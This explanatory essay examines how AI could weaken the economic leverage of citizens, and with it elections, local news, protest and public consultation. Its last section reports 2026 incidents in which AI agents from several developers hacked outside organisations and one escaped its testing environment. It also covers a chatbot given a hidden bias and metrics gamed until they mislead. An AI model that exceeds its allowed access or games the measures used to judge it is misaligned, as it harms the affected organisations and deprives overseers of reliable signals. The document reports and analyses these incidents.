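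### The argument that states serve the people they need

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments serve their citizens largely because they need them. AI could remove that need without anyone planning to seize power. Their argument about states has five steps:

1. States need citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, and they need officials, police and soldiers to carry out orders.
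2. Citizens can withhold these things by striking, evading taxes, refusing orders or rebelling. Rulers have therefore had reason to educate them and give them political rights.
3. AI could do much of the work, generate the profits that the state taxes, and take over much of policing, surveillance and war.
4. Governments will feel pressure to adopt it, because rival states may gain an advantage and because AI administrators would be cheap and, if they worked as intended, obedient.
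5. Citizens might still vote, but a government that no longer needed them would lose less by ignoring them or taking away their rights. It could also stop protests before they grew.

Suppose a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxing wages. If half the workforce strikes, it loses 40 percent of its revenue while the strike lasts. If taxes on AI companies' profits supply 90 percent of revenue and taxes on wages only 10 percent, the same strike costs it 5 percent.

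Nobody can observe a state that runs on AI, so Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a "rentier state", which gets most of its income from oil or another resource. Its rulers tax people lightly, which gives people less reason to demand a say, and the rulers can use the resource income to keep the army and the elite loyal.

The historical evidence for the argument is weaker than its logic. Plantation owners depended on enslaved people but used force to keep them from withholding their work, so being needed is not enough to give people leverage. Kulveit and colleagues also say that mass schooling arose because states depended on their citizens. But one of their sources, by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan (2022), attributes it to rulers who had faced rebellions and wanted schools to teach obedience.

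Some people suspect that governments' dependence on their citizens has done more than elections to keep them responsive. Testing this requires cases in which people gained the vote without becoming more useful to the state.

### Brazil's voting machines

Brazil provided such a case when it switched from paper ballots to electronic voting. Fujiwara (2015) studied the change in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*. Until 1994, Brazilians voted for a state legislator by writing a name or number on a ballot with only written instructions. Nearly a quarter of adults could not read or write a simple note, and many ballots were blank or invalid. The new machines had a keypad like a telephone's, displayed the candidate's photograph and warned voters who entered a wrong number. Election officials mainly wanted to count votes faster, and the head designer called the fall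 in invalid votes "a surprise".

There were not enough machines for the whole country in 1998, so in most states only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters used them. Fujiwara compared municipalities just above and just below this cutoff. Turnout did not differ, but the machines raised the share of ballots that counted by more than 10 percentage points. The gain was 15 to 18 points where illiteracy was above the median and 9 to 11 points where it was below. Left-wing parties also gained votes.

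To find out whether policy changed, Fujiwara used the timing of the switch to voting machines. If one state had 80 percent of its voters in large municipalities and another had 20 percent, those voters would have switched in 1998. The remaining voters, 20 percent in the first state and 80 percent in the second, would have switched in 2002. If the machines increased health spending, it should have grown faster in the first state after 1998 and faster in the second after 2002. Spending across Brazil's states followed this pattern. Another cause could have produced it only if its effect had also shifted from one group of states to the other at the same elections.

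| Outcome | Average | Effect of moving a whole state to machines |
|---|---|---|
| Valid votes as a share of turnout | 83% | +10 points |
| Health care as a share of state spending | 9.9% | +3.4 points |
| Mothers without primary schooling who had at least seven prenatal visits | 36% | +7 points |
| Low-weight births among these mothers | 7.7% | −0.5 points |

These effects built up over eight years. Poor Brazilians relied on the free public health system, while about a quarter of the population, mostly richer people, had access to private care. Fujiwara found no comparable improvement among mothers who had finished primary school. Total state spending did not rise, so the money came from other parts of the budget, mainly administration. The estimate for prenatal visits is imprecise because there are only 27 states, and low birthweight is a sign of poor health, not a measure of deaths.

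*Free or fair elections?* adds that the machines also prevented a common fraud in which officials padded the tally sheets with extra votes after polling ended. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from honest counting instead of easier voting. Either way, politicians had more reason to win over real voters.

### Women and black southerners gain the vote

American states gave women the vote at different times between 1869 and 1920. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller 2008) tested whether public spending and child deaths changed soon after each state's law. Legislators' voting shifted immediately, and local public health spending rose sharply. Fujiwara cites Miller's estimates that health-related spending rose by 36 percent within a year and by 81 percent after five years.

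Much of the money paid for door-to-door campaigns to teach hygiene. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide. The reductions were in infectious diseases that hygiene can prevent, so an unrelated cause, such as rising incomes, is a less likely explanation. But states that gave women the vote may have been moving towards reform anyway, since some women campaigned for both suffrage and public health.

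Politicians also had to believe that women would use their votes. In 1921, a year after women won the vote nationwide, Congress began funding health care for mothers and infants. It let the programme lapse in 1929, under pressure from doctors and after politicians saw that women did not vote as a bloc.

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 is a harder test, because many of the politicians who had to respond had campaigned for segregation. In seven of the eleven southern states, officials used literacy tests to keep black people from registering, however well they could read. The Act abolished the tests. According to *Valuing the Vote* (2012), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, black registration in Mississippi rose from below 8 percent just before the Act to above 50 percent by 1967.

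*Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington, 2012) examined how much money state governments sent to each county. After literacy tests were removed, transfers shifted towards counties with larger black populations more in the states that had used the tests than in other southern states. Removing the tests increased transfers per person by about 5 percent over the next decade and a half for each additional 10 percentage points in a county's black population share. The increase for the average county was 12.4 percent.

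Nearly three quarters of state transfers paid for education, and more black teenagers enrolled in school in the counties that gained. The South had no black governors and few black state legislators in this period, so white politicians must have made most of these decisions. George Wallace of Alabama, who had promised "segregation forever" in 1963, was courting black voters in the 1970s.

Southern history also provides evidence against the idea that economic leverage matters more than votes. Starting in 1890, southern states took the vote from black men, and spending on black schools fell sharply, even though cotton growers depended on black labour. By the time black southerners regained the vote, machines were replacing cotton pickers, harvesting less than a tenth of American cotton in 1950 and more than nine tenths by 1970. Black farm labourers were therefore losing economic leverage just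 as the places where they lived began to receive more state money.

But the vote did not quickly protect them from hunger. In 1967 doctors and visiting senators found malnourished children in the Mississippi Delta, many from families that had lost farm work to machines. Some counties had replaced free surplus food with food stamps, which people had to buy, and many of these families had no wages to buy them with. Help came mainly from the federal government, which lowered the price of stamps after national publicity and made them free for the poorest families in 1971.

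### Do elections reach the poorest?

The newly effective voters were about a tenth of the electorate in Brazil and roughly half of all adults in the United States. Politicians can more safely ignore a smaller group. *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (Ross, 2006) compared countries and found that democracy had little or no effect on infant and child mortality, which is highest among the poor. Democracies spent more on health and education, but the benefits seemed to go to middle- and high-income people.

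Ross argued that earlier studies had favoured democracies by leaving out autocracies with good records. Suppose four autocracies have infant death rates of 40, 60, 100 and 120 per thousand births, but a researcher has data only for the last two. Those two average 110, while all four average 80. Democracies averaging 80 would then appear to save 30 infants per thousand births, although the two kinds of government did equally well.

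Wigley and Akkoyunlu-Wigley (2011), in *The Impact of Regime Type on Health*, discuss two reasons elections might not help the poorest: politicians compete for middle-income voters, and new democracies often lack the parties and associations that could make politicians keep their promises. In their data on 153 countries, a longer history of democracy went with higher life expectancy, even after they controlled for government spending on services. This is only a partial answer to Ross, because average life expectancy can rise without any improvement for the poorest. Fernando Martel García (2014) answered Ross more directly by repeating his analysis, and concluded that democracy was good for the poor after all.

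Studies of African families avoid many of the problems of comparing countries. Kudamatsu (2007), in *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, used surveys from 28 countries to compare babies born to the same mother before and after democratisation. Wigley and Akkoyunlu-Wigley report Kudamatsu's estimate that infant mortality fell by 12 deaths per thousand births, at a time when about 100 in every thousand African babies died in their first year. Ho, Mabeu and Pongou (2026), in *Democracy Reduces Inequality*, also compared births within families and found that democratisation in Africa helped the most vulnerable infants more than others.

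Comparing siblings controls for lasting differences between families, but not for other changes that came with democratisation, such as in foreign aid. It still gives better evidence about poor families than national averages do. The findings may not contradict Ross, because most voters in most African countries in the 1990s were poor. Where most voters are comfortable, a poor minority may gain much less from elections.

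### What oil money does to accountability

Rulers with enough oil can pay soldiers and officials without taxing wages. Michael Ross compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic. Low taxes, generous public spending and well-funded security forces all seemed to contribute.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that countries with oil might have been autocratic even without it. They followed individual countries over long periods and found that governments did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil. They found that oil wealth had made transitions to democracy less likely since then. The later period is more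 relevant to AI if states receive the profits from it. But this debate is mainly about whether autocracies become democratic, and an established democracy may be harder to undermine.

Norway is the usual example of an oil-rich democracy. It already had more than fifty years of universal suffrage when companies found large oil fields off its coast in 1969. The state puts its oil income into a fund and limits annual withdrawals, which pay for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the government's budget. Most of the budget still comes from taxing work, consumption and ordinary businesses. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a resource boom well, but its government has always depended on taxpayers.

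Two studies of local governments examine how elected politicians use money they did not have to raise. Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels (2013) studied Brazilian municipalities that received royalties from offshore oil. These municipalities reported spending much more, but residents' housing, schools and health services improved little, if at all. Luis Martínez found that Colombian municipalities improved public services more when they collected additional property tax than when they received additional oil royalties. Voters in both countries could remove their mayors, so elections did not fully replace the scrutiny that comes with taxation.

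If AI takes people's jobs, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues recommend taxing AI revenue to help people, but warn that redistribution would make citizens dependent on the state and give it economic power over them.

Alaska and Kuwait illustrate how much the protection votes provide depends on secure elections. Alaska has had no personal income tax since 1980 and pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend by about half. Two years later he dropped out of his re-election race shortly before the vote, which was won by a candidate who had promised to restore the full amount. Voters' anger had affected the race, although the legislature still paid less than the old formula required. Kuwait's citizens pay no income tax either, and oil supplies about nine tenths of the state's revenue. In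 May 2024 its emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution. Alaska's governor could not have done that, because federal courts and a much larger country protected the state's elections.

### Who would enforce the result?

In Brazil and the United States, too, the state depended on most of its citizens. The new voters may have had little leverage, but they lived among taxpayers, soldiers and officials who expected governments to obey election results. The suffrage studies are good evidence that votes bring resources to poor people when rulers have to accept the result, but they cannot show whether rulers would keep accepting it if they needed hardly anyone's cooperation.

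Retired people seem to be a counterexample, since they do little paid work but receive large sums from elected governments. They vote in large numbers, which surely helps. But working people have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, so retired people may owe some of their protection to workers' economic leverage.

Unlike most famine victims, people whose work AI had made worthless could be a majority, so they could win an election without other voters' sympathy. They would have trouble enforcing the result if the losing side controlled the police and the army and did not need anyone's labour.

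In an online reply to Kulveit and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that humans would lose control in this way if each AI system reliably did what its designers intended. He was more worried about particular people using AI to seize power. Reliable systems could warn people that they were losing influence and help them to organise. But advice from these systems cannot give an unemployed labourer bargaining power, and the government would have AI advice too.

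AI may also leave rulers more dependent on other people than the argument suggests. Autonomous weapons need maintenance, supplies and someone to give them orders. The power to refuse would then pass to a much smaller group, such as engineers and the heads of AI companies. This would do little to protect everyone else, because a ruler could buy off such a small group, as autocrats do in Plümper and Neumayer's theory.

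In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the oil analogy, arguing that companies as well as governments will invest less in people once AI produces most of their income. They want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. They also want to spread control of the technology widely and strengthen democratic institutions while citizens still have leverage. Norway's experience supports acting early, since its democratic institutions were well established before the oil money arrived. But most people would have to demand these measures before they had lost anything.

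## Is AI weakening elections, news media and protest?

People who want protection before they lose their economic leverage would have to win it through elections, publicity and protest. These also make governments lose support when they allow slow harm, and AI may be weakening all three. People can use chatbots to argue with voters, search engines can answer questions without sending readers to a newspaper, and cameras can identify protesters in a crowd. Researchers have measured parts of each effect, but nobody has yet shown that AI makes a government respond less to hunger or any other slow harm.

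### Can chatbots change what voters believe?

Elections push a government to relieve a slow harm only if voters know about the harm and hold the government responsible. In the 1840s, many British voters blamed Irish landlords, rather than the government, for the famine. Chatbots could similarly weaken electoral pressure if they persuaded people that a harm was exaggerated or that someone else had caused it.

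Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The table gives their results in points on that scale, relative to those of people who chatted about a neutral topic.

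| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | How much more AI achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

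AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

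AI's lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. This matters for slow harms such as chronic undernutrition, because most voters know about them only from what they read or hear.

However, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If a campaign drew 5 percent of voters into one such conversation, the average opinion in the electorate would move by about 0.6 points at first, and about 0.1 points of that shift would remain at the follow-up. Hiding a harm that lasts for years would therefore take repeated conversations, and the campaign would have to find people willing to have them. The study's participants were paid, and the conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes.

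Chatbots can also change voters' opinions of candidates. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved about 10 points. The American shift was probably smaller because Americans had already heard more about their candidates.

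Chatbots' ability to persuade can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) found that talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 percent, and that the effect lasted at least two months. A chatbot with accurate figures could convince a sceptical voter that children in his district are undernourished.

### What happened in the 2026 midterms

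The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first chance for campaigns to use AI advertising on a large scale. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified close to 300 AI-generated ads backed by more than $187 million, compared with about $50,000 in 2024, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. This is an undercount, because the researchers looked for news reports, disclaimers and visible signs of AI and so would miss a fake that nobody noticed, as the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains.

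More than 90 percent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Strategists it quoted thought the ads had made little difference, and one of them, the Democrat Basil Smikle, suggested that the ads' frequent absurdity could be the reason. They may be right, but the defeats are poor evidence for it, because polls had already predicted a Democratic landslide and the Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. The election is also poor evidence about the effect of the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, since a 30-second video can't answer a voter's objections.

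Foreign campaigns seem to have reached few voters. CNA reports that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. Iranian operatives had more success with newspapers. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that they used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and placed almost 100 fabricated stories, mostly about relations between Iran and the United States, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Outlets with hardly any editors are easier to fool this way, whatever the subject.

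Loss of trust may do more damage to reporting on slow harm than any single fake. When the *Statesman* published photographs of starving people in Calcutta in 1943, officials could not plausibly claim that a machine had made them, as a minister could today. Ahmed reports that most of the popular chatbots that colleagues at the Brennan Center tested in 2026 could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. In the same tests, the chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories.

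Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this kind of denial on more than 15,000 Americans in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). Politicians regained some support by falsely dismissing a written report of a scandal as misinformation, but the tactic did not work against video. The experiments ran from 2020 to 2022, when convincing fake video was much rarer, so the tactic may work better against video now.

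### Who pays for reporting if readers stop clicking?

A newspaper needs income from readers or advertisers to send a reporter to a poor district, and many of its readers arrive through Google. People can get an answer from AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above many search results, without visiting the newspaper's website.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured how Google's AI summaries affect clicks to outside websites. They ran a randomised experiment with 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For some of them, the extension removed the summaries and moved the other results up, and hardly anyone noticed. On searches where Google would normally show a summary, people clicked ordinary links to outside websites 0.61 times per search when the summary was hidden and 0.38 times when they saw it. In the latest figures,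 the reduction is 39.8 percent. Agarwal and Sen found that the summaries brought no measurable gain in people's satisfaction with their searches, and that links inside the summaries accounted for only about 8 percent of clicks.

Summaries appeared in about 42 percent of searches, so the loss over all searches was closer to 15 percent. That loss will grow if Google shows summaries more often. The experiment covered all kinds of desktop searches, so the loss for news may differ.

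Google searches sent about a third fewer readers to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2026*. This is a rough measure, since changes in Google's rankings and in people's interest in the news could explain part of the drop.

Lost visits cost publishers advertising income and chances to sell subscriptions, but it is less clear whether newsrooms have shrunk as a result. Zhao and Berman (2025) found in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* that the share of publishers' job advertisements for editorial and content work rose after ChatGPT appeared. But their main analysis ends in May 2024, when Google introduced its summaries, and a share can rise while the number of jobs falls. They also found that about three quarters of the top publishers told AI companies'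 crawlers to stay off their sites. Visits to large publishers fell by about 7 percent in the six weeks after they did so, which suggests that refusing to supply AI companies may also lose publishers readers.

Lower income also makes newspapers cheaper to silence, according to Besley and Prat's model of media capture. In an example with invented numbers, a government would not pay 14 million to silence seven newspapers, because holding office is worth only 12 million to it. If lost clicks cut the value of an exclusive by 15 percent, the cost falls to 11.9 million and the government buys their silence. Licensing payments from AI companies could replace some of the lost income, but Agarwal and Sen warn that publishers might then come to depend heavily on Google.

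Local newspapers are the least able to absorb a loss of readers. Northwestern University's *State of Local News* (2025) counted more than 130 American newspaper closures in a year and 213 counties with no local news source. The country has lost nearly 40 percent of its local newspapers since 2005. AI is taking readers from an already weak industry, but it did not cause most of these closures, since advertisers had moved to the internet long before.

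### How well do AI assistants report the news?

The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026 found that weekly use of AI chatbots for news had risen from 7 to 10 percent worldwide, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Of those who use chatbots for news, 44 percent trust the answers, and only 4 percent regularly click through to the sources.

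AI assistants' answers about the news do not yet deserve much trust. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters check about 3,000 answers from four leading assistants. The journalists found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, most often missing or misleading sources, and major factual errors in 20 percent. The companies have released better models since then, so these rates may have fallen.

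Even accurate chatbots could leave people unaware of hunger in a remote district. A newspaper can tell readers about it even if they had never heard of the place, whereas a chatbot mostly answers questions people already think to ask. And if no reporter has visited the district, a perfect summary of the news will still leave it out.

### Cheaper investigation, translation and early warning

AI can also help the reporters who remain. *Missing in Chicago* won a Pulitzer Prize for local reporting in 2024. Two small non-profit newsrooms, City Bureau and the Invisible Institute, produced it using machine learning to search thousands of police misconduct files for complaints that officers had neglected missing-person cases, most of which concern black residents. They could not have read that many files by hand. Reporters could search records of pension delays, rejected ration cards or hospital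 deaths in the same way if officials released them.

Translation could matter most in countries like India, where Besley and Burgess linked more responsive relief mainly to newspapers in regional languages. Jugalbandi, a chatbot launched in India in 2023, answers questions about government welfare programmes over WhatsApp in several Indian languages. A labourer who learns from it that he is entitled to rations can claim them, or complain if he is turned away. It is still uncertain whether such tools lead to more successful claims.

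The evidence on early warning is better. *Predicting Food Crises Using News Streams* (Ananth Balashankar, Lakshminarayanan Subramanian and Samuel Fraiberger, 2023) used machine learning to extract signs of trouble from 11.2 million news articles. Adding these signs to the usual data on prices, rainfall and conflict substantially improved forecasts of food insecurity in districts of 21 countries, up to twelve months ahead. But the method depends on reporters writing about local conditions. If their newspapers close or the state censors them, the forecasts will get worse where they are most needed.

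### Surveillance and protest

Protest can work where elections do not, and people can protest without waiting for a polling day. Labourers on Maharashtra's relief works used marches and strikes to demand better pay. AI makes protest riskier if police can use it to identify everyone in a crowd from camera footage.

The best evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined news data on more than 9,000 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' purchasing contracts. They found that local police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. To test whether the technology reduced unrest, they used the weather, since people are more likely to protest on a fine day. Good weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts went on to develop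 more software, including for commercial customers, so spending on repression helped to pay for better AI.

The result is based on protests that reached the news, so if the same local governments also became better at censorship, the study would overstate the fall in unrest. The study also ends before the recent advances in AI, which have made it much easier to search video and messages.

Xu Xu's earlier paper *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) bears more directly on slow harm. It compared Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance systems at different times. Once counties had the systems, they arrested more activists and spent more on public security, but provided fewer public goods. Xu's explanation is that a government has to keep everyone reasonably content when it doesn't know who its opponents are, but only needs to arrest them once it can find them. If he is right, surveillance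 can make a government neglect people who never planned to protest.

Surveillance has not made protest impossible, even in China. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid lockdowns, and the government dropped most of its restrictions within weeks. Police later traced many participants through phone data and cameras. Cameras deter people only if they expect the authorities to act on the recordings. In Hungary, a 2025 law banned Pride marches and allowed police to identify participants with facial recognition, but a very large crowd marched in Budapest that June. The police later said they would not penalise people for attending.

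Protests over slow harms have brought down governments. In September 2025, young people in Madagascar began demonstrating against constant water and power cuts, and within three weeks the president had lost office. An elite army unit decided the outcome by siding with the protesters. A government that could rely on machines instead of soldiers would be less vulnerable to troops changing sides, but no country has yet shown that it can replace soldiers in this way.

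### Polls, petitions and public comments

Officials also learn what people want from opinion polls and public consultations, and AI can imitate the public in both. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8 percent of the checks meant to catch bots and careless people. He calculated that 10 to 52 false responses, at about five cents each, would have been enough to change the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 American election. So few would have been enough because the race was nearly tied, and hiding a large majority would take far more.

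The danger of AI programs posing as respondents is greatest in online polls that anyone can join. Pollsters who recruit people by post from lists of home addresses are harder to fool. The surveys that matter most for chronic undernutrition are safer still, because their staff visit homes and weigh the children. However, a government can cancel such a survey or suppress its results.

Public comments have much weaker protection. Fakes were common before modern chatbots. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 repeal of American internet rules were fake. AI makes it easy to word each fake comment differently, so officials can no longer find fakes by looking for identical text.

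In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area narrowly rejected rules to phase out gas heaters, which add to air pollution, a slow harm. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that opponents had sent more than 20,000 comments through an AI-assisted campaign platform. When the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written the comments. The comments may not have decided the vote, since gas companies and some local governments had also lobbied against the rules. But if officials respond by discounting all written comments, people with a real complaint about polluted air will lose an inexpensive way to make it.

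AI can also make consultation more useful. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, tested a system that reads the opinions of a small group and drafts a statement its members might all accept. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterward. The drafts gave weight to minority criticisms, which could help people who would lose a simple majority vote. Still, a group can only discuss the harms its members know about, and governments do not have to adopt what the group agrees on.

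### Which channel matters most for slow harms?

For slow harms in a democracy, local reporting is probably the channel whose loss would matter most. Voters can't punish a government for a harm they haven't heard of, and people rarely protest about a problem that worsens slightly each year until someone shows them that it is widespread. Publicity alone may still achieve little, as Kalahandi shows.

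The evidence that AI is weakening local reporting is strong only for the first step, the loss of readers. A randomised experiment shows that AI summaries reduce clicks to websites, and traffic figures suggest that news publishers are losing readers. It is plausible that losing readers leads to fewer local reporters, and that having fewer reporters leads to worse famine relief, but nobody has measured either effect for AI. The evidence on AI persuasion is better, but it comes from single conversations with paid volunteers, and the effect mostly wears off.

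Protest matters most where people have no free press or competitive elections. The evidence of harm is more worrying in these places because it includes a fall in public goods as well as in unrest. But almost all of it comes from one country and from the years before AI could hold a conversation.

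## What if an AI system or its developer controls the reports of its harm?

The first reports of a famine usually come from people who did not cause it, such as journalists, nurses and relief workers. But when an AI system does harm, the best evidence may be in its developer's files, and the developer can choose when to release it. An AI service can also influence what the public reads about the harm. AI systems could also improve the figures people use to judge them while the conditions those figures are meant to measure get worse.

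### How quickly did companies report the incidents of 2026?

In 2026 several companies found that their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into other organisations' computers, mostly during tests. The last column shows the time from the start of each incident until the public learned whose AI was responsible.

| Developer and affected party | Start | How the news came out | Time |
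|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, which hosts AI software | 11 July | Hugging Face reported an attack by an AI agent on 16 July; OpenAI said on 21 July that the agent was its own | 10 days |
| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September; the government announced it on 24 September | 98 days |
| Google: three companies | May | the testing firm told Google in late July; Google confirmed it after questions from The Wall Street Journal | over 3 months |
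| Anthropic: three organisations | April | Anthropic disclosed its own cases on 30 July | 3 to 4 months |

OpenAI did not realise that its agent had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face announced the attack, according to Satter, Seetharaman and Cai in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI said their article contained inaccuracies but did not identify any. After the announcement, OpenAI also searched its old records for similar cases, which led to the Australian discovery.

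OpenAI had about 50 petabytes of data to search and used AI to select material for human reviewers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. It had found the Medicare case by 12 August but waited another 29 days to tell Australia. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, conceded that the company should have been much faster.

The Australian government was slow too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails that a minister tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the message until the next day. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it four days later. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". The government's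 systems had not detected the intrusion, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes, so the agency might never have learned of it without OpenAI's email.

Google decided the public did not need to know that Gemini had breached three companies during a cybersecurity test. It had informed the companies and federal authorities, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports Google's reasoning that the companies had suffered no harm and the model had stopped by itself. Google may have been right about the harm, but outsiders could not check that without knowing about the incident. Anthropic did better, though it came forward nine days after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, which may have prompted Anthropic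 to check.

Affected organisations do not always want publicity either. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control* reports that OpenAI lets each one decide whether to be named, and that several asked for confidentiality. A developer can therefore notify every victim while the public learns little about what happened to whom.

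These incidents were sudden, so they are only indirect evidence about slow harm. An intrusion has a date, a victim and computer logs, yet the Australian one still took 98 days to become public. If an AI system wrongly refused benefits to a few families every week, no single day would look unusual, and the families might never hear of one another. A three-month delay matters less when a harm builds over ten years, and the greater danger is that nobody looks for the harm. The damage in 2026 was also small. Australia's deputy prime minister called the Medicare incident "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Nobody yet knows how a company would behave if disclosure threatened its survival.

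### Could an AI service hide criticism of its owner?

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found that it had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee. Users could find the instruction because it was written down and Grok would reveal it. A developer could create the same bias through training, and users would then have no written instruction to find.

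People can still ask a rival's chatbot the same question. As with media capture, one owner cannot suppress a story that other outlets are free to report. Comparing chatbots works less well for omissions, because a person has to know about an incident to notice that a chatbot left it out. Google has an unusually strong position because it both develops Gemini and places AI summaries above many search results, but there is no public evidence that it has filtered news about Gemini.

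Checking AI answers one at a time may miss the harm they do together. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues describe government as a loop in which citizens send demands, officials act on them, and citizens respond to the results. They argue that a single AI-generated comment or recommendation may be harmless while millions of them distort what officials take to be public demand.

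### When the figures improve and conditions get worse

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes how people can optimise a useful metric so far that going further does no good or causes harm.

Suppose a state uses AI to run its ration system and judges it by the number of complaints:

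complaints = wrongful refusals × share of refused families who complain.

If the system wrongly refuses food to 1,000 families and 30 percent complain, officials receive 300 complaints. The system could reduce that number by making fewer mistakes or by making it harder to complain. If it wrongly refuses 1,500 families but only 8 percent complain, officials receive 120 complaints. Complaints have fallen by 60 percent, although 50 percent more families have lost their food. This can happen without anyone intending it, because developers who keep every change that reduces complaints may keep changes that discourage families from complaining.

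Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, extended this problem to a whole society. Paul Christiano is an AI safety researcher, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading someone to vote for a candidate. It works badly for helping that person decide whether the candidate would make society better.
2. Machine learning widens the gap because it can try an enormous number of strategies.
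3. Institutions therefore become better at meeting their targets than at serving their purposes. A police force could reduce complaints by hiding its failures and intimidating citizens.
4. At first people notice and correct the measures. As the systems become more complicated, people have to leave the corrections to AI as well, which again pursues something easy to measure.

In Christiano's account, there may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them really will be getting richer for a while. Sen's argument requires a disaster to give visible signs before most of the damage occurs, but in the disaster Christiano describes, those signs become unreliable.

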